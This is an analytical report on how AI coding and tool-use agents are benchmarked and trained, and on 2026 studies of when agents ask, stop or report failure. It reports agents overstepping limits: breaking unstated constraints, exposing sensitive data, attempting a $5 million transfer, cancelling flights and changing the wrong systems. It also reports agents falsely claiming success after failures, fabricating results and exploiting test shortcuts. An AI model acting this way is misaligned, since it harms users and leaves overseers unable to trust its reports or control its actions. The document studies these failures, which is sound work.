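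The benchmarks may not be the only reason these agents are trained to work alone. Developers and their customers may want such agents, and choose benchmarks that measure that ability. Moonshot advertises Kimi K3 as sustaining long engineering sessions "with minimal human oversight", a product goal that doesn't depend on SWE-bench. None of the laboratories has published a case in which users liked a training change but it rejected the change for lowering a score. Still, under the benchmarks' scoring rules, a developer who made its coding agent ask better questions would barely improve its scores in these tables.

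### Training tasks that resemble the tests

The best direct evidence that benchmarks shaped training comes from *Kimi K2*. Moonshot says that ACEBench's "comprehensive data synthesis framework" helped inspire the pipeline that produced K2's tool-use examples, and it also uses ACEBench as one of its two main tests of tool use. The inspiration was the way ACEBench's developers generate functions and dialogues, and Moonshot doesn't mention using any of the test items.

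K2's scores are moderate evidence that the pipeline improved its tool use in general rather than fitting it narrowly to ACEBench. Narrow fitting should have made K2 stand out on ACEBench, but it leads DeepSeek-V3 there by only 3.8 points and is 3.6 points behind GPT-4.1. Its leads on the airline and telecom parts of τ²-Bench are far larger. The evidence is only moderate because all the models score close together on ACEBench.

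Other training tasks resemble the benchmarks in form. Moonshot and Zhipu train on GitHub issues with unit tests, which is the format of SWE-bench, and Zhipu calls its collection of tasks a "realistic software-development benchmark". The agents that build coding tasks for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* must specify which tests should change from failing to passing and which should keep passing, as SWE-bench does. Zhipu's search questions, with facts spread over several pages and details deliberately obscured, look a lot like BrowseComp questions.

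Training tasks that share a benchmark's format weren't necessarily copied from it. GitHub is the obvious source of checkable coding tasks for training or testing, because it has a huge number of issues for which developers have already written a fix and a test. Whatever the reason for the shared format, if training and benchmark both consist of complete-looking requests, hidden tests and no user, the benchmark can't show that an agent never learned to ask questions.

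Zhipu itself warns that a model may overfit to predefined benchmarks, and gives this as its reason for adding manual evaluations such as CC-Bench.

### Longer tasks in 2026

SWE-bench Verified lost its central place in 2026. OpenAI, which had released it in 2024, withdrew its support in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve, out of 500 in the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

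That makes at least 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. In the calendar example, the flaw would be a test that accepts only 28 February and so rejects a program that sensibly returns 1 March. An agent can pass such a test by luck or by remembering the developers' fix, whereas in real work it could ask which date was wanted. At the top of the scale, a few extra points on SWE-bench Verified may therefore reflect memory or luck as much as skill.

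The newer lists concentrate on longer tasks. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3*, from July 2026, lists 9 coding benchmarks and 22 under the heading "Agentic", and leaves out SWE-bench Verified. The coding benchmarks include SWE-Marathon and FrontierSWE, and the agentic ones cover spreadsheets, finance, legal research and office software. Moonshot took several of its scores for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from that model's release blog, including those on DeepSWE, ProgramBench and SWE-Marathon, so Zhipu is aiming at the same long coding tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its own open-weight model is second to GLM-5.2 among open-weight models on five benchmarks, including AutomationBench, which covers office workflows, and GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks.

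DeepSeek's list for V4.1-Flash has neither SWE-bench Verified nor TAU-bench. It includes three editions of Terminal-Bench, which show how quickly a test can become too easy and how much harder its replacement can be:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.9 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.6 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
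| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1 | 43.3 | 51.8 |

The four models score within three points of each other on the oldest edition, but on the newest, Opus 5 scores about four times as high as Kimi K3.

The new tasks also reward hours of unattended work. DeepSeek ran V4.1-Flash on FrontierSWE v2, leaving out the tasks that need a GPU. A single agent scored 10.5% after one hour and 28.2% after 20 hours, while a team of agents reached 32.9%. Nobody is there to answer questions, so an agent that stopped after an hour to check whether it had understood the request would only lose time.

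Some of the new benchmarks give more credit for partial results than those of 2025 did. For a benchmark of legal work, Moonshot reports the share of individual criteria that the model meets. In ProgramBench, the agent writes a program that has to pass a hidden test suite. Moonshot's table gives Kimi K3 77.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol 77.6, which are probably averages that credit partly working programs. DeepSeek counts a program only if its score is at least 0.95, and on that measure K3 has 17.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 23.0%. K3's narrow lead becomes a clear deficit under the stricter scoring, although differences in the harness may contribute.

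Refusing a task can still lower a model's score. Moonshot's in-house Kimi Code Bench 2.0 has 80 tasks, some of them related to security, and GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards made it refuse 10. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8, against 72.9 for Kimi K3. If a refused task counts as 0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 74 on the 70 tasks it attempted, slightly more than K3 did on all 80. To its credit, Moonshot discloses the refusals in a footnote, but readers who see only the table would think GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at programming. The score doesn't show whether the refusals were justified.

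A model's score on the same benchmark can vary with the laboratory and the harness, which makes scores hard to compare. Kimi K3 has 30.8 on AutomationBench in Moonshot's table and 46.7 in DeepSeek's, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score differs by a similar amount, so the two laboratories must have used different versions, subsets or scoring rules. On DeepSWE, V4.1-Flash scored between 65.5% and 74.2% depending on the harness, with the same tasks and 500-step limit. DeepSeek's main table uses the highest score, which puts V4.1-Flash just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 74.0%. DeepSeek chose that harness to follow the benchmark's official set-up, but with most of the other harnesses V4.1-Flash would have scored below Claude Opus 5.

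Agents also look for shortcuts in tests, as they do in training. Before running the coding benchmarks, DeepSeek cut off internet access, removed the Git history and deleted stored packages and compiled files that might contain a solution. It still saw V4.1-Flash take apart core Linux packages to find vulnerabilities during CyberGym, a security benchmark, though such behavior is partly to be expected in a security test.

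### Is there a test for asking?

Neither the Kimi K3 model card nor the V4.1-Flash report lists a benchmark that specifically tests whether a model asks the user a question or gets permission before acting. The closest in the K3 list is τ³-Banking, the only TAU benchmark among its 31 coding and agentic benchmarks. K3 scored 33.4 on it, the highest of the six models in the table. All six scored poorly, but without separate scores for conversation, policy and banking knowledge, we can't tell whether this was because they asked poor questions.

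Some of the office benchmarks could reward an agent for pointing out a gap in its instructions, if a rubric includes that criterion. But the agent would get credit for a remark in the finished document, when it might already have spent three hours on the wrong version. A question beforehand would be more useful to someone who could have cleared up the gap.

Among the 2025 reports, K2's safety evaluation comes closest to testing whether a model acts only with permission. Moonshot used Promptfoo, a tool that generates adversarial prompts, and included a category called "Excessive Agency" which, judging by its name, checks for actions beyond what the model is allowed to do. But Moonshot generated only three prompts per language for each combination of category and attack method, and merged the results with ten other categories, including hallucination and political opinions, under the heading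 of misinformation. K2 passed 97.28% of the tests in that group when the prompts were plain. This combined figure doesn't show whether K2 asks before spending someone's money. Moonshot also notes that some of these tests are better suited to models with access to tools than to the set-up it used.

Outside researchers have started to fill this gap. *EA-Bench* (2026) gives agents instructions with missing, redundant or conflicting information, and it covers Kimi K3 among other models. A laboratory could add such a test to its results table with little effort, but it would then have to publish the result even when a rival's model asks better questions.

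## How the released models behave when tasks are long or unclear

Most independent tests of when agents ask questions, stop and report failure are from 2026. They cover successors of the four models, such as Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The laboratories trained these successors differently from the 2025 models and have only partly disclosed what changed.

### How often agents ask

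*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 agent tasks and six less informative versions of each. Each version makes the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (what the agent may do) either ambiguous or missing. For example, one task is to count the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the request is for a suitable summary. In the version with a missing goal, the request names the file but not what to produce.

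The team tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash (version 0731), DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0813), GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. Each model ran in four harnesses, three times per version of each task, which makes 20,160 runs with a limit of 300 seconds each. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same model's average on the full request. A run succeeds if the agent completes the task and keeps to all the constraints, including any that the request leaves out. The averages over all models and harnesses, in percent, were:

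| Request | Runs with a question | Task completed | Constraints kept | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2 | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 31.8 | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7 | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 15.6 | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8 | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
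| Constraint missing | 4.9 | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Even when the request didn't state a goal, the agents asked for clarification in fewer than a third of runs. They asked least about constraints, probably because an agent can finish the work without knowing them. When the request left out a constraint, the agents completed slightly more tasks than with the full request, but they broke the constraint in every run they completed.

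It can be fair to fail an agent for breaking an unstated rule, because many of these rules protect credentials and private records, which a careful person wouldn't open without a reason. In the Codex harness, GLM-5.3 exposed sensitive data in 0.7% of runs when the request included the restriction and in 95.0% when it didn't. The tool descriptions could also differ between versions, so the wording of the request may not account for the whole difference.

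How often a model asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, the percentage of runs with a question was:

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.6 | 9.5 | 33.0 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.9 | 13.4 | 47.3 | 3.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 32.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 19.4 |

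The NullClaw harness made the DeepSeek and GLM models ask questions far more often but had little effect on the GPT models. Across all four harnesses, DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked most often, in an average of 18.2% of runs. Across the three harnesses other than NullClaw, its average was 8.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol asked most often, at 14.0%.

### Searching on instead of asking

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, gave search agents a simulated user who did answer. They wrote 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several searches to answer and contain 463 ambiguities or factual errors, about 2.2 per question. When an agent asked about one of these, the user gave it a prepared clue. Each agent worked with a neutral prompt and then with a hint that the question might be ambiguous:

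| Model | Questions per task, neutral | Questions per task, with hint | Correct answers, neutral | Correct answers, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.64 | 1.10 | 35.5% | 38.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.54 | 1.14 | 29.4% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.49 | 1.19 | 28.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.07 | 0.42 | 12.3% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 39.8% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 1.40 | 40.8% | 53.1% |

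With the neutral prompt, Qwen3.6-Max asked roughly one question every 14 tasks. It was weak at noticing when it needed to ask, but 89.5% of the questions it did ask helped it past the obstacle, compared with 82% to 86% for the other three Chinese models in the table.

Agents that searched, found the ambiguity and then asked about it got past it 93.4% of the time on average. Those that guessed after little searching succeeded 56.5% of the time, and those that searched repeatedly and then guessed, 51.9%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 95.7%, 63.2% and 50.8%. The agents chose when to ask, so they may have asked about the easier ambiguities. But when Tao and colleagues tested V4-Pro on questions without ambiguity, its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 74.4%, so missing information did cause many of its failures.

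One would expect agents to search repeatedly if they were trained on search questions that always have an answer on the web and never involve a user. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse when they searched repeatedly than when they guessed early, so the problem isn't specific to the Chinese models.

*AM-Bench* suggests that answering the agents' questions would help most when the goal is missing, raising estimated success from 12.5% to 36.6%. When constraints are missing, the estimated gain is only about 3 percentage points because the agents rarely asked about them. These estimates are optimistic, since they assume that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start.

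Some agents also asked questions when nothing was missing from the request. Agents given the full request asked 6.3 percentage points more often in NullClaw than in the other harnesses, so at least 6.3% of those NullClaw runs contained an unnecessary question. In the search test, the hint seems to have produced mostly useful questions. Accuracy at detecting ambiguity rose from 57.0% to 73.3% for Kimi-K2.6 and from 57.9% to 72.1% for GLM-5.1, even though unnecessary questions count as mistakes.

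*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found another large difference between Kimi and Qwen across 21 scenarios in a category called "Speed / Impatience". With thinking enabled, Kimi K2.5 asked for clarification in 34 of 105 responses and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in 1. GPT-5.4 asked in 11.

### Stopping at the right time

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing parameter, a failed tool or conflicting evidence. The agent has to complete the sound task, and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. Including sound tasks prevents an agent from doing well by stopping at every difficulty.

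The team tested 17 models and ran each task once. The table includes the Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models, which all ran in OpenClaw, and three leading closed models, which ran in their developers' own harnesses. The last four columns show how often the model also stopped correctly, as a percentage of the pairs in which it completed the sound task.

| Model | Both tasks right | Stopped correctly, all categories | Missing parameter | Tool failure | High stakes |
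|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4 | 53.2 | 72.2 | 56.2 | 58.3 |
| GLM-5 | 47.8 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 57.1 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4 | 50.2 | 67.4 | 31.0 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 42.3 | 56.3 | 46.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4 | 77.6 | 73.0 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5 | 65.7 | 76.1 | 60.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 | 59.8 | 71.2 | 92.9 | 51.0 |

Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's 10.0% on high-stakes tasks is far below every other model's score in the table. In one simulated task, it and two other models tried to transfer $5 million, and the payment failed only because the balance was too low.

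Kimi K2.5 has a different weakness: it often did too little in this harness, even when it had no reason to stop. In 37.6% of the tasks where it should have stopped, it did not take the harmful action but also did not tell the user that anything was wrong. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user doesn't know what to fix. Kimi K2.5 also completed only about two thirds of the sound tasks, judging by the ratio of the first two columns in each category, while the GLM and DeepSeek models completed more than 80%.

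Agents don't always check before they act. Seven of the 17 models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the simulated traveller without a flight. When the reason to stop appeared only partway through a task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool result.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found similar risks in software operations. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, and varied how clearly each version identified the action, its target and its possible consequences. The agents could run commands without asking for approval. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agents changed the wrong thing or went beyond the request in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. They made many more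 wrong changes when the target was unclear, but were barely less likely to act when there were signs that the action would affect a shared production system.

Requiring approval for each command would only partly solve this. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, and Ji and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of pressure to ask users for fewer confirmations.

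### Claims of success after a failure

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 conversations that model developers and others had submitted to the public leaderboard of τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark. The eight models included GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In 616 of the 1,730 failed conversations (36%, or about 6% of all conversations), the agent ended by claiming that it had completed the task. A program identified these claims from typical phrases, and human reviewers agreed with it on 91.5% of the 200 conversations they checked.

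Qwen3-Max-Thinking made false claims in 79% of its failures, the highest rate, compared with 13% for GPT-5.2, the lowest. Qwen's extended reasoning didn't prevent false claims, because the model used it to justify them instead of checking the result.

False claims appeared in 45% of failed airline conversations and 47% of failed retail ones, but only 3% of failed telecom ones. In telecom, the simulated customer can check on the phone whether the connection works. This may discourage false claims, although telecom tasks differ in other ways too.

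Advani also tested whether five language models could detect the false claims. None scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. Moonshot and Zhipu use language models to judge which tool-use rollouts succeeded. If these judges make the same mistake, some false claims will end up in the next model's training data. Neither laboratory has published its judge's error rate on such claims.

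Instructions can greatly reduce false reports. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gave six models tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, and people checked 3,600 responses written under different instructions. With the baseline prompt, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses. An instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a stricter one that required evidence for each claim reduced it to 0.8%. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that adding one sentence naming a failure state reduced made-up results about tenfold, and the same sentence worked in three other harnesses.

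*Fabrication After Tool Failure* attributes most of the problem to tools that fail silently, and reports that agents are honest once told about the failure. The 22.8% in *Failure-Transparent Agents* suggests that telling them isn't always enough, because the tool failures were visible to those models.

Small models can also skip the tools. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) gave agents tasks without the tools they needed, and Qwen3.5-9B most often continued anyway and gave an apparently correct answer. In 91 of 100 such cases checked across the models, the agent had used none of the required tools. The agents may have remembered the answers from their training data, since the tasks came from public datasets.

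### Evidence on long runs

Moonshot makes the strongest claims about persistence. It says Kimi K2 Thinking can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. Its announcement of *Kimi K3* describes a 48-hour run in which K3 designed a small chip and tested it in simulation. For a report on the history of AI chips, K3 made more than 2,800 web searches and page requests and more than 1,100 command-line data requests. These examples show that long runs are possible, but Moonshot doesn't report how many similar attempts failed.

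More steps don't necessarily improve the result. *GSM-Agent* (2025) tested models including Kimi-K2-Instruct, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 on controlled tool-use tasks and found that closed models generally gained more from longer interaction than open ones. In *AM-Bench*, agents used more tokens on average when the context was ambiguous than when they had the full request (181,000 versus 107,000), but they succeeded less often (27.8% versus 76.5%). They probably spent many of the extra tokens comparing possible data sources when they could have asked the user which one to use.

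When requests were incomplete, DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed to finish within the 300-second limit in 17.5% of runs, and GLM-5.3 in 9.7%. The figure was at most 1.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two GPT models. These figures are only weak evidence of persistence, because an agent can also run out of time when its model generates text slowly.

Agents also sometimes stop without explaining what they need. In 141 runs in the Codex harness, GLM-5.3 was given a task with a missing goal. It kept to the constraints but left the task unfinished in 112 of these runs. It asked for clarification in 55 of the 112 and didn't in the other 57, although some of the 57 may have run out of time.

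None of these tests measures how often an agent repeats a failing tool call before it changes its approach or returns the task to the user. The tool-failure tasks in *AgentAbstain* come closest, but they only show whether the agent eventually stopped. The independent evidence on persistence is therefore much weaker than the evidence on asking.

### What the developers admit

Moonshot lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations. When K3 encounters a minor problem or an unclear instruction, "it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". Moonshot says this happens because K3's training emphasises long, difficult tasks. Developers rarely trace a specific fault in an agent's behaviour to its training, but Moonshot gives no measurements or comparisons to support this explanation.

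Moonshot advises developers to write explicit limits into the system prompt or a project's instruction file. The results for GLM-5.3 suggest that this can work well for limits the user thinks of in advance, but it can't help with limits the user forgot or choices that come up only during the task.

Moonshot also warns that K3 can become unstable if the harness doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning, or if a user switches to K3 mid-session. Poor behaviour in an unsuitable harness might therefore be unrelated to what K3 learned about asking or persisting. The warning about proactiveness appears in the announcement but not in the *Kimi K3* model card, so someone who downloads the model could easily miss it.

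DeepSeek (2026) recommends V4 for "general agent tasks" in its model card and lists no limitations on the model's behaviour. DeepSeek was more open about V3.2, acknowledging in that model's report that redundant checking makes some rollouts too long.

### How much can the recipes explain?

The harness can affect behaviour more than the choice of model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's runs include a question to the user about 16 times as often in NullClaw as in OpenClaw, although the model's parameters are the same. In Codex, by contrast, the rate is between 7.2% and 13.1% for all five models in *AM-Bench*. The rate for GLM-5.3 in NullClaw is more than ten times that for V4-Pro in OpenClaw, and someone who compared only those two might wrongly attribute the difference to Zhipu's use of simulated users in training.

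In *AgentAbstain*, closed models stopped correctly on 62.4% of the tasks where they had a reason to stop, compared with 53.1% for open-weight models. Changing the harness for four models didn't remove this gap, so the harness doesn't fully explain it.

*GLM-4.5* is the only one of the four original reports that describes practice with simulated users during RL, but the later GLM models don't stand out as they should if that practice had a strong and lasting effect. GLM-5.3 asked slightly less often than both DeepSeek models in *AM-Bench*, and GLM-5.1 asked fewer questions than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 in the search test with the neutral prompt. GLM-5 was better than the Kimi and DeepSeek models at stopping overall, but not when a parameter was missing, which is the situation closest to GLM-4.5's practice with users. These results are evidence against a simple link between that practice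 and the later models' behavior, but not against simulated users in general, because Zhipu may have changed the training for GLM-5.

The Qwen results are more consistent, though they come from three different models. Qwen3.6-Max and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B rarely asked questions, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking often claimed success after failing. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* doesn't describe a simulated user, which would fit these results. But *Kimi K2* doesn't describe one in RL either, and Kimi K2.5 asked questions in about a third of its responses in the same test where Qwen3.5 asked once.

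Comparing two generations from one laboratory removes some of these differences. *AgentAbstain* tested DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro in the same harness and found that V4 Pro was much worse at stopping before high-stakes actions. For V4 Pro, DeepSeek replaced the final stage of mixed RL with distillation from specialist models. It also introduced a new architecture and more than doubled the total parameter count, to 1.6 trillion, so the change in training may not be the cause.

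None of these studies isolates the effect of a training recipe, which would require training the same base model with different recipes and testing the results with the same prompt, harness and thinking mode. The closest evidence comes from smaller models. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Scale AI used RL to reward a 32-billion-parameter model for asking about real gaps and penalise it for unnecessary questions. The model became better at both asking and completing tasks, including in other domains. In an ablation by Lyu and colleagues, training with incomplete requests and a simulated user also improved task success. Both experiments show that training can improve how an agent handles missing information, but neither measures how much of the difference between Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 comes from their training.
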